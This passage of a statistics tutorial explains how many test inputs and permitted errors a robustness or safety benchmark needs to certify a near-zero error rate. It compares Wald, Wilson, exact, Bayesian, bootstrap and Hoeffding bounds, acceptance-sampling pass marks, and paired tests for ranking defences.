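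When the safe rate is half the unsafe one, a clean result multiplies the odds by about $e^{-np_u/2}$ and a single failure by about $2e^{-np_u/2}$. The two results have equal and opposite effects when the product of these factors is 1, which happens at $np_u=\ln 2$, or about 0.69. One failure therefore outweighs a clean result if a model with the unsafe rate would average fewer than about 0.69 failures over the whole test. This threshold corresponds to an unsafe rate of 0.13% for 520 prompts and about seven in a million for 100,000.

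Above that rate, Kaur finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure, by a factor of 1.4 for 520 prompts and an unsafe rate of 1%. This comparison of sizes is correct but easy to misread, because both results favor the safer rate in this example. A model with a 1% failure rate would fail about five times in 520 prompts and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer rate. Kaur notes that a single failure starts to favor the safer rate at twice the crossing rate, about 0.27% here. A single failure counts against the model and is weaker evidence than a clean result only when the unsafe rate is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

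The argument also depends heavily on the two rates chosen. When failures are very rare, the ratio for one failure approaches $p_u/p_s$, so Kaur's limit of a doubling (one bit of evidence) comes entirely from setting the safe rate at half the unsafe one. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.001% instead, one failure in 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the unsafe rate by about 60, raising its probability from 50% to 98%, while no failures lowers it only to 37%. If the safe rate is zero, one confirmed failure rules that rate out.

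Kaur separates whether the model can produce a particular harmful output at all from how often it fails. A reproduced failure is strong evidence that the model can produce the output, unless the test often reports false failures. A clean result gives almost no evidence on this question if the output would be rare anyway. Kaur warns against comparing the strength of a failure as evidence of capability with the strength of a clean result as evidence about the failure rate, which would make the failure look about 18 times as strong.

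Comparing two error rates helps benchmark organisers check their design, but it doesn't replace the confidence bound. A defence above the 0.1% ceiling might have an error rate of 0.11% or 5%, and each gives a different likelihood ratio. To combine these ratios, organisers must judge how common each error rate is among submitted defences.

### How prior beliefs change the reading

The share of passes that are false depends on how many of the submitted defences are bad. Suppose research groups submit 1,000 defences to a test with 2,995 answered inputs, where a perfect score is a pass. If 900 are bad, with a true error rate just above 0.1%, and 100 are good, with a rate of 0.01%, then about 45 bad defences and 74 good ones pass, so 38% of the passes are false. If 100 are bad and 900 are good, about 5 bad defences and 667 good ones pass the same test at the same confidence level, and fewer than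 1% of the passes are false.

Bayesian statistics expresses such background knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible error rates before the test. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the test result to give a posterior distribution. With a uniform prior, which treats every error rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, 2,995 correct answers give a 95% probability that the true rate is below 0.1%, so anyone who holds that prior can read the confidence level as a probability. But on the bird-or-bicycle task, the uniform prior assigns a 50% probability to a submitted defence doing worse than guessing.

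Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, object to uniform priors for the same reason. They also show that priors meant to express ignorance give very different results when the count is zero. After ten trials without an event, the posterior's 95% upper bound on the event rate ranges from almost zero to 23.8%, depending on which of these priors the analyst uses.

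Winkler and colleagues recommend using real background knowledge instead, and illustrate this with an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. A dye that radiologists inject to improve their images causes serious reactions in 0.15% of patients. A new dye has caused none in its first 167 patients, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on its reaction rate. Winkler and colleagues choose a prior with an average of 0.15%, the old dye's rate, and a 95% chance that the new rate is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the rule-of-three bound.

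Most of that improvement comes from the shape of the prior. The distribution they fitted to meet both conditions puts more than half of its probability on rates below one in a hundred million, which amounts to assuming that the new dye is probably harmless. A less extreme prior with the same average (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 666) gives a limit of 0.36%. Someone who uses a prior to argue that a small benchmark is enough should therefore show how the answer changes under other reasonable priors.

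An upper bound can also mislead when people use it as an estimate, even if it seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues describe a screening programme that flagged the daughter of one of them, Smith, for a metabolic disorder that affects one baby in 250,000. The programme had already tested about 13,000 newborns without a positive result. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gives a probability of about 2% that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of the rate, which drew on expert advice, gives about 5%.

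With a benchmark, the problem arises when someone uses the upper bound to forecast errors in use. After 800 correct answers, the upper bound is 0.37%, which would give a forecast of about 370 errors in the next 100,000 answered inputs. With a uniform prior, the average error rate after those answers is 0.125%, which gives a forecast of about 125.

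## Which confidence interval to use when accuracy is close to 100%

The exact binomial bound is one of several ways to turn an error count into an upper limit on the true error rate. These methods nearly agree at ordinary accuracies, but not after a perfect score. With no errors in 2,000 answered inputs, the exact method gives a 95% upper bound of 0.150%, above the running example's 0.1% ceiling. A popular Bayesian method gives 0.096%, below the ceiling, and the usual textbook formula gives zero.

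### Narrow intervals with large relative uncertainty

The standard deviation of an error rate measured on $n$ examples is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which shrinks as the true rate $p$ approaches zero. A model with 70% accuracy on 10,000 examples has a 95% interval of about ±0.9 percentage points. A model with 10 errors on 10,000 examples has an exact 95% interval for its error rate from 0.048% to 0.184%, which is about 13 times narrower.

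Relative to the error rate, however, the second result is much less certain. The first model's error rate is 30%, give or take about 3% of that figure. The second model's true rate could be half the measured one or nearly double it. Dividing the standard deviation by $p$ shows why:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}\quad\text{for small }p$$

Since $np$ is the expected number of errors, relative precision depends on how many errors the test finds, regardless of how many examples it contains. Estimating a 30% error rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 900 examples, while a 0.1% rate takes about 384,000.

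The number of errors also follows a nearly symmetrical bell curve when a test produces hundreds of them, but its distribution is skewed when only a few are expected. If three errors are expected, the count cannot fall more than three below that average but can rise well above it. Methods that assume a bell curve are therefore least accurate when errors are rare, as they are in a robustness benchmark with accuracy close to 100%.

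### How each bound is built

Suppose a defence makes $k$ errors on $n$ answered inputs, so its measured error rate is $\hat p=k/n$. For a one-sided 95% bound, let $z=1.645$, because 5% of a normal distribution lies more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

The Wald bound is the textbook normal approximation. It adds $z$ standard deviations to the measured rate, and it estimates the standard deviation from that same measured rate:

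$$\hat p+z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

The Wald interval's upper bound on the error rate is the observed error rate plus a margin calculated from it. If a model makes fewer errors on the test than its true error rate would predict, both the observed rate and the margin are smaller, which lowers the bound. If it makes no errors, both are zero, so the bound is zero regardless of the number of test examples.

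The Wilson bound also uses the normal curve, but it takes the standard deviation from the candidate true rate. It is the largest $p$ that lies within $z$ of its own standard deviations of the measured rate, so it solves

$$p-\hat p=z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $\hat p=0$, the solution is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, or about $2.71/n$.

The exact (Clopper-Pearson) bound comes straight from the binomial distribution. For $k$ errors, it is the $p$ that solves

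$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=0.05$$

With no errors, it is about $3/n$, the rule of three.

The Bayesian bounds start from a Beta$(a,b)$ prior on the error rate. After $k$ errors on $n$ test examples, the posterior is Beta$(k+a,\,n-k+b)$, and the bound is the error rate that has 95% of the posterior probability below it. The prior has the same effect as adding $a$ errors and $b$ correct answers to the test results. The uniform prior adds one of each, while the Jeffreys prior adds half of each and so puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100% than the uniform prior does.

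*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Thulin, 2013) gives the exact bound as the 95% point of Beta$(k+1,\,n-k)$. This is the uniform-prior bound with one fewer correct answer, so the two are almost identical on a large test.

The Agresti-Coull method adds imaginary results to the Wald formula. For a one-sided 95% bound it adds about 1.35 errors and 1.35 correct answers.

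| Method | Bound after no errors | Chance of no errors at that rate | Perfect answers needed for a 0.1% ceiling | Bound after 4 errors in 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wald | 0 | 100% | 1 | 0.91% |
| Jeffreys prior | 1.92/n | 15% | 1,920 | 1.05% |
| Wilson | 2.71/n | 6.7% | 2,703 | 1.11% |
| Uniform prior | 3.00/n | 5.0% | 2,994 | 1.14% |
| Exact | 3.00/n | 5.0% | 2,995 | 1.14% |
| Agresti-Coull | 3.27/n | 3.8% | 3,263 | 1.14% |

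The third column follows from the second because, at a true error rate of $c/n$, the chance of no errors is close to $e^{-c}$. A defence whose error rate is just above the ceiling has about the same chance of wrongly passing if the organisers use the smallest test that the method allows.

With the Jeffreys bound, organisers would need 36% fewer examples than with the exact bound, but a false pass would be almost three times as likely. With the Wald bound, a defence could pass by answering a single input correctly.

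The last column uses TRADESv2's result against the spatial attack in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, taken here as 4 errors in 800 examples. The Wald upper bound on the error rate is then 0.91%. A defence with that true error rate would make 4 or fewer errors in about 15% of tests, three times the 5% that a 95% bound should allow.

### One-sided and two-sided limits

Most software returns a two-sided interval by default. A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side, so its upper limit is a one-sided 97.5% bound if the method is accurate. *Two-sided confidence interval of a binomial proportion* (2021) makes this point about adverse events in medicine, where someone who claims that the event rate is below the upper limit takes about a 2.5% risk of being wrong.

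If a model makes no errors on $n$ inputs, the upper limit of the exact two-sided 95% interval is about $3.69/n$. Organisers who used this limit for the 0.1% ceiling would need 3,688 answered inputs and would get 97.5% confidence instead of the 95% they wanted. They can get the one-sided 95% bound from the upper limit of a two-sided 90% interval.

A method that works well for two-sided intervals can still fail as a one-sided bound. Liu and Kott, in *Evaluating Alternative One-Sided Coverage Intervals for a Proportion*, explain that an interval may miss the true value too often on one side and too rarely on the other, so that the two faults cancel out. A pass-or-fail decision depends only on the upper limit of the error rate, so the faults cannot cancel. After a perfect score on $n$ examples, even the two-sided 95% Jeffreys interval has an upper limit of only $2.51/n$, and a defence with that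 true error rate has an 8% chance of making no errors.

Liu and Kott calculated how well ten one-sided methods work with 30 observations. The Jeffreys bound missed the true rate much too often when that rate was near 0% or 100%. They preferred two methods that correct for the skewed distribution, but in the worst case the intervals from these methods contained the true rate only 88% and 90.1% of the time. The exact method's intervals always contained it at least 95% of the time.

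### How often the intervals miss

A confidence interval's "capture rate" is the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. Statisticians call this coverage, but coverage already means the share of inputs that a model answers.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured how often confidence intervals captured the true accuracy on simulated language-model benchmarks. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They simulated tests of 3 to 100 questions, with true accuracies drawn uniformly from 0% to 100%. At 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation captured the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

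That shortfall is small because most of the simulated models had accuracy well below 100%. For a model with a true error rate of 0.1%, a Wald interval from 100 questions contains the true rate in only about 9.5% of tests. In the other 90.5%, the model makes no errors, so the interval includes only zero and misses the true rate.

A larger test does not reliably solve the problem. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, give an example with a true error rate of 0.5%. The probability that the 95% Wald interval contains this rate rises to 94.5% at 591 examples, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of tests have exactly one error, and the interval for that result barely includes 0.5% at 591 examples but no longer does at 592.

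The running example has the same problem. With 2,995 answered inputs and one error, the one-sided Wald upper bound is 0.088%, which is below 0.1%, so a defence would pass with either zero errors or one. If the true error rate were 0.1%, the defence would have a 20% chance of passing, but the claim allows only 5%.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared more methods on simulated pass-or-fail tests of up to 100 items, with true pass rates from 2% to 98%. The results for two-sided 95% intervals show both what the exact method costs and what it prevents:

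| Method | Average capture rate | Worst capture rate | Average width, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% | 23 |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 21 |
| Jeffreys prior | 95.6% | 89.0% | 20 |
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% | 18 |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 18 |

The Wilson and Jeffreys intervals also fall short on larger tests. Thulin found that with 250 observations, the lowest capture rate over true rates from 1% to 99% was about 88% for Jeffreys, 93% for Wilson and 94% for Agresti-Coull. With 2,000 observations, the minimum for Jeffreys and Wilson was still no higher than 94%.

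Adjustments to the Wilson interval have not removed the gaps in its coverage. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) compares ten intervals across 9,900 combinations of sample size and true rate. The best of the ten contained the true rate at least 95% of the time in only 75% of the combinations.

### Why the bootstrap returns zero

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results. It draws $n$ results at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed ones and computes the error rate of the new sample. It repeats this thousands of times, and the spread of the error rates gives the confidence interval.

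If the model made no errors, every bootstrap resample has an error rate of zero, so the interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues saw bootstrap error bars shrink to zero width on a mathematics competition with 15 questions. Drawing more resamples does not widen the interval, and neither does using a larger test if the model also makes no errors on it.

The bootstrap's upper bound on the error rate is still too low when the test produces one error. The resamples contain one error on average, and the one-sided 95% bootstrap bound is about $3/n$, compared with $4.74/n$ for the exact bound. A defence with a true error rate of $3/n$ makes at most one error in about 20% of tests, so observing one error does not rule out rates above $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

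In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) proposes adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before resampling. After a perfect score, this gives a one-sided bound of about $3/n$ on the error rate, close to the exact value. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because adding two of each would give about $5/n$. Anglin recommends the method mainly for measures such as the F1 score, which combines two proportions and has no simple interval formula. An error rate has an exact formula, so a benchmark with a pass mark doesn't need to resample.

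### Why the experts disagree about the exact interval

Much of the general advice is against the exact interval. Bowyer and colleagues call it overly conservative and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. Arawjo recommends Wilson, although the Jeffreys interval scored slightly better on a measure that combines the interval's width with its misses of the true value. Anglin prefers Agresti-Coull for its simplicity but considers the exact and Wilson intervals reasonable. Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 observations and Agresti-Coull for more.

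This advice suits someone who wants error bars on many ordinary results, such as a table of models with accuracies between 50% and 95%. Across many such intervals, it does little harm if the capture rate is slightly low for one model and slightly high for another, and narrower intervals make the table more useful. The Wilson interval is a good default here. Agresti-Coull is easier to compute by hand, and a Bayesian interval suits readers who accept its prior and want a probability for the true rate.

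With a pass-or-fail certificate, the organisers promise that a defence with an error rate above the ceiling has at most a 5% chance of passing. A high average capture rate over other error rates does not guarantee this. On a robustness benchmark, the true rates that matter are those near 0% or 100%. This undercuts an argument Thulin reports for judging intervals by their average capture rate, which is that the worst capture rates usually occur near those extremes, and that this part of the range may be uninteresting.

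The general advice is also based on simulations with lower accuracies than the 99.9% that the running example requires. Anglin tested accuracies up to 95%, and Arawjo tested up to 98%.

*Bias, variance, and confidence intervals for efficiency estimators in particle physics experiments* (2021) also recommends the exact interval when being conservative is essential and the Wilson interval for most other purposes. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) calls the exact method the gold standard for intervals that split the allowed error equally between the two sides, because the chance of error on each side stays within its half at every true rate.

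The exact method and the uniform prior give practically the same upper bound on a rare error. After 10 errors in 10,000, the exact two-sided interval runs from 0.048% to 0.184%, and the uniform-prior interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend runs from 0.055% to 0.184%. The exact interval is wider only at the lower end, which does not affect whether a defence passes, so part of the complaint about its width does not apply to a certificate.

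By Thulin's formulas, the exact bound is on average about $1/(2n)$ further from the true rate than the Jeffreys bound, or 0.017 percentage points with 2,995 inputs. Correcting an approximate interval until its worst capture rate reaches 95% also makes it wider. In Thulin's example, with a true rate of 50%, a two-sided Jeffreys interval corrected this way needed 186 more observations than the exact interval to reach the same width.

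The size of the test also affects how conservative the exact bound is at the ceiling. With 2,995 answered inputs, a defence at the 0.1% ceiling has a 4.996% chance of passing, almost the full 5% permitted. With 4,000, the chance falls to 1.8%, because even one error gives a bound of 0.119%, so only a perfect score passes. Organisers can keep the chance close to 5% by choosing the test size and the pass mark together.

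### The cost of a loose inequality

A bound can be valid and still require far too many examples. Machine-learning theory often uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for the average of any independent scores between 0 and 1. For an error rate, it limits the chance that the measured rate falls below the true one by $t$ or more:

$$P(\hat p\le p-t)\le e^{-2nt^2}$$

To rule out a true rate above 0.1% after no errors, organisers set $t=0.001$ and the right-hand side to 0.05:

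$$n\ge\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 0.001^2}\approx 1{,}497{,}867$$

Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million examples, 500 times the 2,995 that the exact bound requires. After 2,995 correct answers with no errors, it only bounds the error rate at 2.2%.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound because it allows for the largest variance that scores between 0 and 1 can have, 0.25. Pass-or-fail results with a 0.1% error rate have a variance of about 0.001. When the test finds no errors, the Hoeffding bound on the error rate also shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$ rather than $1/n$, so halving it takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many.

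Other general inequalities require fewer examples. The Chernoff bound, which uses the binomial distribution, reduces to $(1-p)^n$ when there are no errors, so it also requires 2,995 examples. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality estimates the variance from the scores and requires about 8,600.

People use Hoeffding's inequality partly because, unlike the binomial formula, it also applies to graded scores, such as 0 for a safe response, ½ for a borderline one and 1 for a harmful one. Abraham recommends Norbert Gaffke's interval for such data in *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026). Vlassis and Thomas proved in 2026 that this interval's capture rate never falls below the stated level.

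Abraham compared intervals for scores of 0, ½ and 1. With 30 observations, Gaffke's interval had an average width of 0.27, compared with 0.47 for Hoeffding's. The Wald interval captured the true average only 31% of the time in the worst case. For pass-or-fail results, Gaffke's interval matches the exact interval. If all $n$ responses are safe, its one-sided upper bound on the average harm score is again $1-0.05^{1/n}$, so a benchmark with graded scores also needs 2,995 safe responses, with no failures, to support the claim that the average is at most 0.001.

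## Setting a pass mark that allows some errors

A perfect-score rule keeps out bad defences, but it also fails many good ones. A defence with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the running example's ceiling, makes 0.3 errors on average over 2,995 answered inputs. It has a 74% chance of making none, so the rule wrongly fails it 26% of the time.

Adding examples makes the problem worse if the pass mark stays at 100%, and this can happen gradually as a test suite grows. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for testing companies' AI agents, requires a 100% pass rate on safety and abstention rules, and an agent passes a case only if it succeeds in all of several repeated runs. Testers also add a case for each failure they fix and never remove any. Suppose an agent has a 0.01% chance of failing each run, independent of the other runs and of the suite's age. The same agent would pass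 a suite of 1,000 runs 90% of the time and a suite of 10,000 runs 37% of the time.

### Choosing the test size and the permitted errors together

Buyers of manufactured goods and food face the same problem, since they cannot inspect every item in a shipment. In acceptance sampling, they draw a random sample of $n$ items and accept the shipment if at most $c$ are defective. The UN food agency's guide to the method, FAO's *Information document for the General guidelines on sampling (CXG 50-2004)*, calls the chance of accepting a bad shipment the consumer's risk and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. In a robustness challenge, these are the chances of a false pass and a false fail.

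A defence with true error rate $p$ passes if it makes at most $c$ errors on $n$ answered inputs, which happens with probability

$$P_{\text{pass}}(p)=\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{n}{i}p^i(1-p)^{n-i}$$

A plot of this probability against $p$ is the test's operating characteristic curve. NIST's *Choosing a Sampling Plan with a given OC Curve* gives an example in which the buyer checks 52 items and accepts the shipment if at most three are defective. The buyer accepts a shipment 99.8% of the time if 1% of its items are defective, about half the time if 7% are, and 11.5% of the time if 12% are. The curve always slopes, so any test will give some defences near the ceiling the wrong verdict.

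What the organisers can do is fix two points on the curve. They choose a bad error rate $p_b$, which is the ceiling, and a good one $p_g$, at which they want a defence to pass nearly always. If $\beta$ is the largest acceptable chance of a false pass and $\alpha$ the largest acceptable chance of a false fail, they need

$$P_{\text{pass}}(p_b)\le\beta\qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{pass}}(p_g)\ge 1-\alpha$$

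No simple formula gives $n$ and $c$, but a short program can find them. For each $c$, starting from zero, it finds the smallest $n$ that satisfies the condition on false passes, and it stops at the first $c$ for which the good defence also passes often enough. For a ceiling of 0.1% and a 5% chance of a false pass, the search gives these pass marks:

| Errors permitted | Answered inputs needed | Lowest accuracy that passes | Error rate at which a defence passes 95% of the time |
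|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 100% | 0.0017% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 99.979% | 0.0075% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 99.968% | 0.013% |
| 3 | 7,752 | 99.961% | 0.018% |
| 5 | 10,511 | 99.952% | 0.025% |

To have a 95% chance of passing, a team needs a defence almost 60 times better than the ceiling under the perfect-score rule, but only about eight times better under a rule that allows two errors.

The next table gives the chance of passing at several true error rates, using the test sizes above.

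| True error rate | 0 errors permitted | 1 error | 2 errors | 3 errors | 5 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 74% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 0.02% | 55% | 75% | 87% | 93% | 98% |
| 0.03% | 41% | 58% | 71% | 79% | 90% |
| 0.05% | 22% | 31% | 39% | 46% | 57% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

A defence whose true error rate is at the ceiling has the same 5% chance of passing in every column, so allowing errors does not weaken the claim as long as the number of inputs increases to match. Allowing two errors on the original 2,995 inputs would raise the chance of a false pass from 5% to 42%.

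In the running example, suppose the organisers want a defence with a 0.01% error rate to pass at least 95% of the time. Allowing one error gives that defence a 92% chance of passing, and allowing two gives it 97%, so they choose $c=2$. After rounding the test size up, they set the pass mark at no more than two errors in 6,300 answered inputs, which is about twice as many examples as the perfect-score rule requires. Allowing a third error would require roughly 1,450 more examples and raise the defence's chance of passing by only two percentage points.

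A pass also becomes somewhat more trustworthy. In the earlier batch of 900 bad defences and 100 good ones, 38% of passes under the perfect-score rule were false. With the new pass mark, about 45 bad defences and 97 good ones pass, so 32% of passes are false.

Teams will usually test a defence themselves before they submit it, and a good defence can pass their test and then fail the official one. FAO's guide describes the same situation between a food producer and a buyer who use identical sampling plans. The chance of a pass followed by a fail is the probability of passing multiplied by the probability of failing, and it peaks at 25% when the shipment has an even chance of acceptance. For the 0.01% defence, this chance is 19% under the perfect-score rule and about 2.5% with two permitted errors.

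### What a narrower margin costs

The test needs only 6,300 inputs largely because the good rate is set at 0.01%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), which covers the testing of AI systems, instead sets the good rate at half the permitted failure rate, which would be 0.05% in the running example. To pass a defence with that rate 95% of the time while limiting false passes to 5%, the organisers would need about 31,400 answered inputs and would permit 22 errors. If they accepted an 80% chance of passing, they would need about 19,400 inputs and would permit 12 errors.

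The test needs more examples when the two error rates are close because they produce similar counts. FAO's guide shows the same effect with discoloured milk powder. The customer can tolerate up to 20% discoloured powder, and the plan has to reject a shipment at that level 90% of the time. If the plan should also accept shipments with 5% discoloured powder 95% of the time, it needs 38 samples. It needs 109 if the shipments to be accepted have 10% discoloured powder, and 500 if they have 15%.

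The organisers need to estimate roughly how good the submitted defences will be. If serious entries have error rates near 0.05%, a test that allows two errors will fail most of them. If entries are either very weak or almost perfect, requiring a perfect score works almost as well and needs half as many test examples.

Some organisers will still dislike a rule that lets a defence pass after a known error. FAO's guide says zero-error plans are common in food inspection and suggests that people choose them partly because allowing defects looks like accepting defective goods. But a shipment that passes a zero-error plan may also contain defects. The guide reserves these plans for more critical hazards, such as pathogens and foreign matter, for which plans are designed around the consumer's risk alone. A benchmark could reasonably reserve a zero-error rule for errors so serious that a single one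 disqualifies a defence, whatever its error rate. The running example's claim is about a rate, and two errors in 6,300 answered inputs are consistent with it.

### A pass mark equal to the claim

Setting the pass mark at the accuracy the benchmark is supposed to demonstrate is a common mistake, because a defence can pass with a lower true accuracy. For a claim of 99.9% accuracy, a pass mark of 99.9% allows one error on 1,000 answered inputs. A defence with a true error rate of 0.1% would pass 74% of such tests, and one with a rate of 0.2%, twice the claimed maximum, would pass 41%. One error in 1,000 gives a 95% upper bound of 0.47% on the error rate, so a defence that just passes has shown an accuracy of only about 99.5%.

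A larger test helps only against defences whose error rate is well above the ceiling. With 10,000 answered inputs and ten permitted errors, a defence with a 0.2% error rate passes just 1% of the time, but one with a 0.1% error rate still passes 58% of the time. With 100,000 inputs and 100 permitted errors, the 0.1% defence passes 53% of the time. Its chance of passing approaches one half because a defence exactly at the ceiling scores above its own average about as often as below it. To reduce that chance to 5%, the organisers have to set the pass mark above the claimed accuracy, by a margin that shrinks as the test grows. If they permit two errors in 6,294 inputs, the measured error rate can be at most 0.032%. If they permit 100 errors, the test needs about 118,000 inputs, and the measured rate has to be below 0.085%.

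The same mistake is worse on a small test. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) recommends running each ordinary test of an AI agent ten times and requiring a success rate of at least 90%. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes this check in 74% of attempts, and one failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 39%. For riskier tests, such as those that involve personal data or logging in, it recommends 50 runs without a failure, which supports a claim that the failure rate is at most 5.8%. Both rules will catch an agent that fails often, but passing them doesn't show that failures are rare.

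The top grade in AILuminate, the safety benchmark for language models, has the same weakness if its 0.1% limit is read as a claim about the true rate. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). A model can therefore have at most 11 violations if the rate must be under 0.1%, as MLCommons words the goal, or 12 if exactly 0.1% is enough. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get the grade in 46% of tests under the stricter reading and 58% under the looser one. To support the 0.1% figure with 95% confidence, the grade would have to allow no more than six violations, even if every prompt were an independent draw and the grader made no mistakes.

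Certifiers of fingerprint and face readers avoid the mistake by applying the limit to the confidence bound instead of the measured rate. In its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login technology, limits how often a device may turn away its rightful user. At the basic level, the upper end of an 80% confidence interval for that rate must be below 7%. The FIDO Alliance also expects manufacturers to aim well below the limit so that chance variation does not make them fail. Teams in a robustness challenge can plan such a margin only if the organisers publish the test size and the number of permitted errors in advance.

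Failing such a rule does not show that a defence is bad, so organisers may want a third verdict. In *AgentAssay* (2026), an agent passes if the whole confidence interval for its success rate is at or above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. In one example with 50 trials and an 85% threshold, the result is inconclusive because the interval starts at 78.9%.

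In the running example, with one-sided 95% bounds, a defence passes if it makes at most two errors in 6,300 answered inputs. Twelve or more errors are good evidence that the true rate is above 0.1%. With three to eleven errors the result is inconclusive, so a scoreboard that printed "fail" for a defence with three errors would mislead readers.

### Ranking two near-perfect defences

Challenges with a scoreboard also invite people to compare defences, which usually takes more examples than checking one defence against a ceiling. Kaur calculates that a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 3,679 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A two-sided test, which looks for a difference in either direction, needs 4,670.

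A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With the 520 prompts of AdvBench, the power to detect this fall is 22.6%, so the benchmark is much too small for ranking. It is still large enough for certification, because a perfect score on the same prompts supports a ceiling of 1%.

Lower error rates need larger tests here too. By the same calculation, telling a 0.1% error rate from a 0.05% one takes about 37,000 answered inputs per defence, nearly six times the size of the running example's test.

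Testing both defences on the same examples can reduce that number. Some images are hard for every model, and a defence that happens to be tested on more of them will look worse. Bowyer and colleagues explain that using the same images for both cancels out this effect and makes the comparison more precise, as long as the two defences tend to fail on the same inputs.

The usual method for paired results is McNemar's test. It counts only the examples that one defence gets right and the other gets wrong, because the rest do not favour either defence. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) therefore treats the number of these disagreements as the effective sample size. If the defences are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like a fair coin toss. The tester calculates how often fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed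 disagreements.

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of shared examples that such a comparison needs:

$$N=\frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{(p_A-p_B)^2}$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two defences' error rates, and $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between their results on one example. When the error rates are similar, this variance is close to the share of examples on which the defences disagree. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 and $z_\beta$ is 0.842.

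Pairing cuts the number of examples needed to roughly a third at best, depending on how much the defences' errors overlap. If defences with error rates of 0.1% and 0.05% fail independently, they disagree on about 0.15% of examples, and the formula again gives about 37,000. If the better defence fails only on images that the worse one also gets wrong, they disagree on 0.05%, and the formula gives about 12,400. An exact calculation gives about 13,400, because the normal approximation behind the formula is poor when there are so few disagreements.

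Across 40 comparisons between models on ordinary language-model benchmarks, Kotawala found that the formula for separate samples required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the formula for paired samples. Even with pairing, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few questions to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. In one of these, two models differed by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions. The gap was significant at the 5% level under one version of McNemar's test ($p=0.049$) but not under the exact version ($p=0.054$).

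Near-perfect defences also produce very few disagreements. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing the fairness of language models, reports how uneven a split must be for the exact test to detect it with 80% power. With nine disagreements, about 91% must go the same way. Detecting a three-to-one split takes about 30 disagreements. Two defences with independent errors at rates of 0.1% and 0.033% would split their disagreements three to one, but producing 30 disagreements would take about 22,500 shared examples.

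A small gap in error counts can be weak evidence that one classifier is more robust than another, as the top of the bird-or-bicycle scoreboard shows. If each classifier answered 800 inputs, LLR_ADV_TRAIN made no errors against the spatial attack and TRADESv2 made four. Suppose the attacks on both started from the same photographs, and LLR_ADV_TRAIN correctly answered the four that TRADESv2 got wrong. If each disagreement were equally likely to favour either classifier, all four would favour LLR_ADV_TRAIN one time in 16, or 6.25%. That misses the 5% level, though a fifth such error would have met it. Ziegler and colleagues counted two errors for one of their classifiers and three for another, which is even weaker evidence of a difference.

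The boundary attack adds four more errors for TRADESv2 and none for LLR_ADV_TRAIN. All eight disagreements would favor LLR_ADV_TRAIN by chance only one time in 256, so the two columns together are fairly good evidence that it withstands these attacks better. The evidence is weaker if the same few photographs caused the errors in both columns, or if LLR_ADV_TRAIN abstained on some of them. The scoreboard does not show whether either happened.

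## Counting only the inputs the model answers

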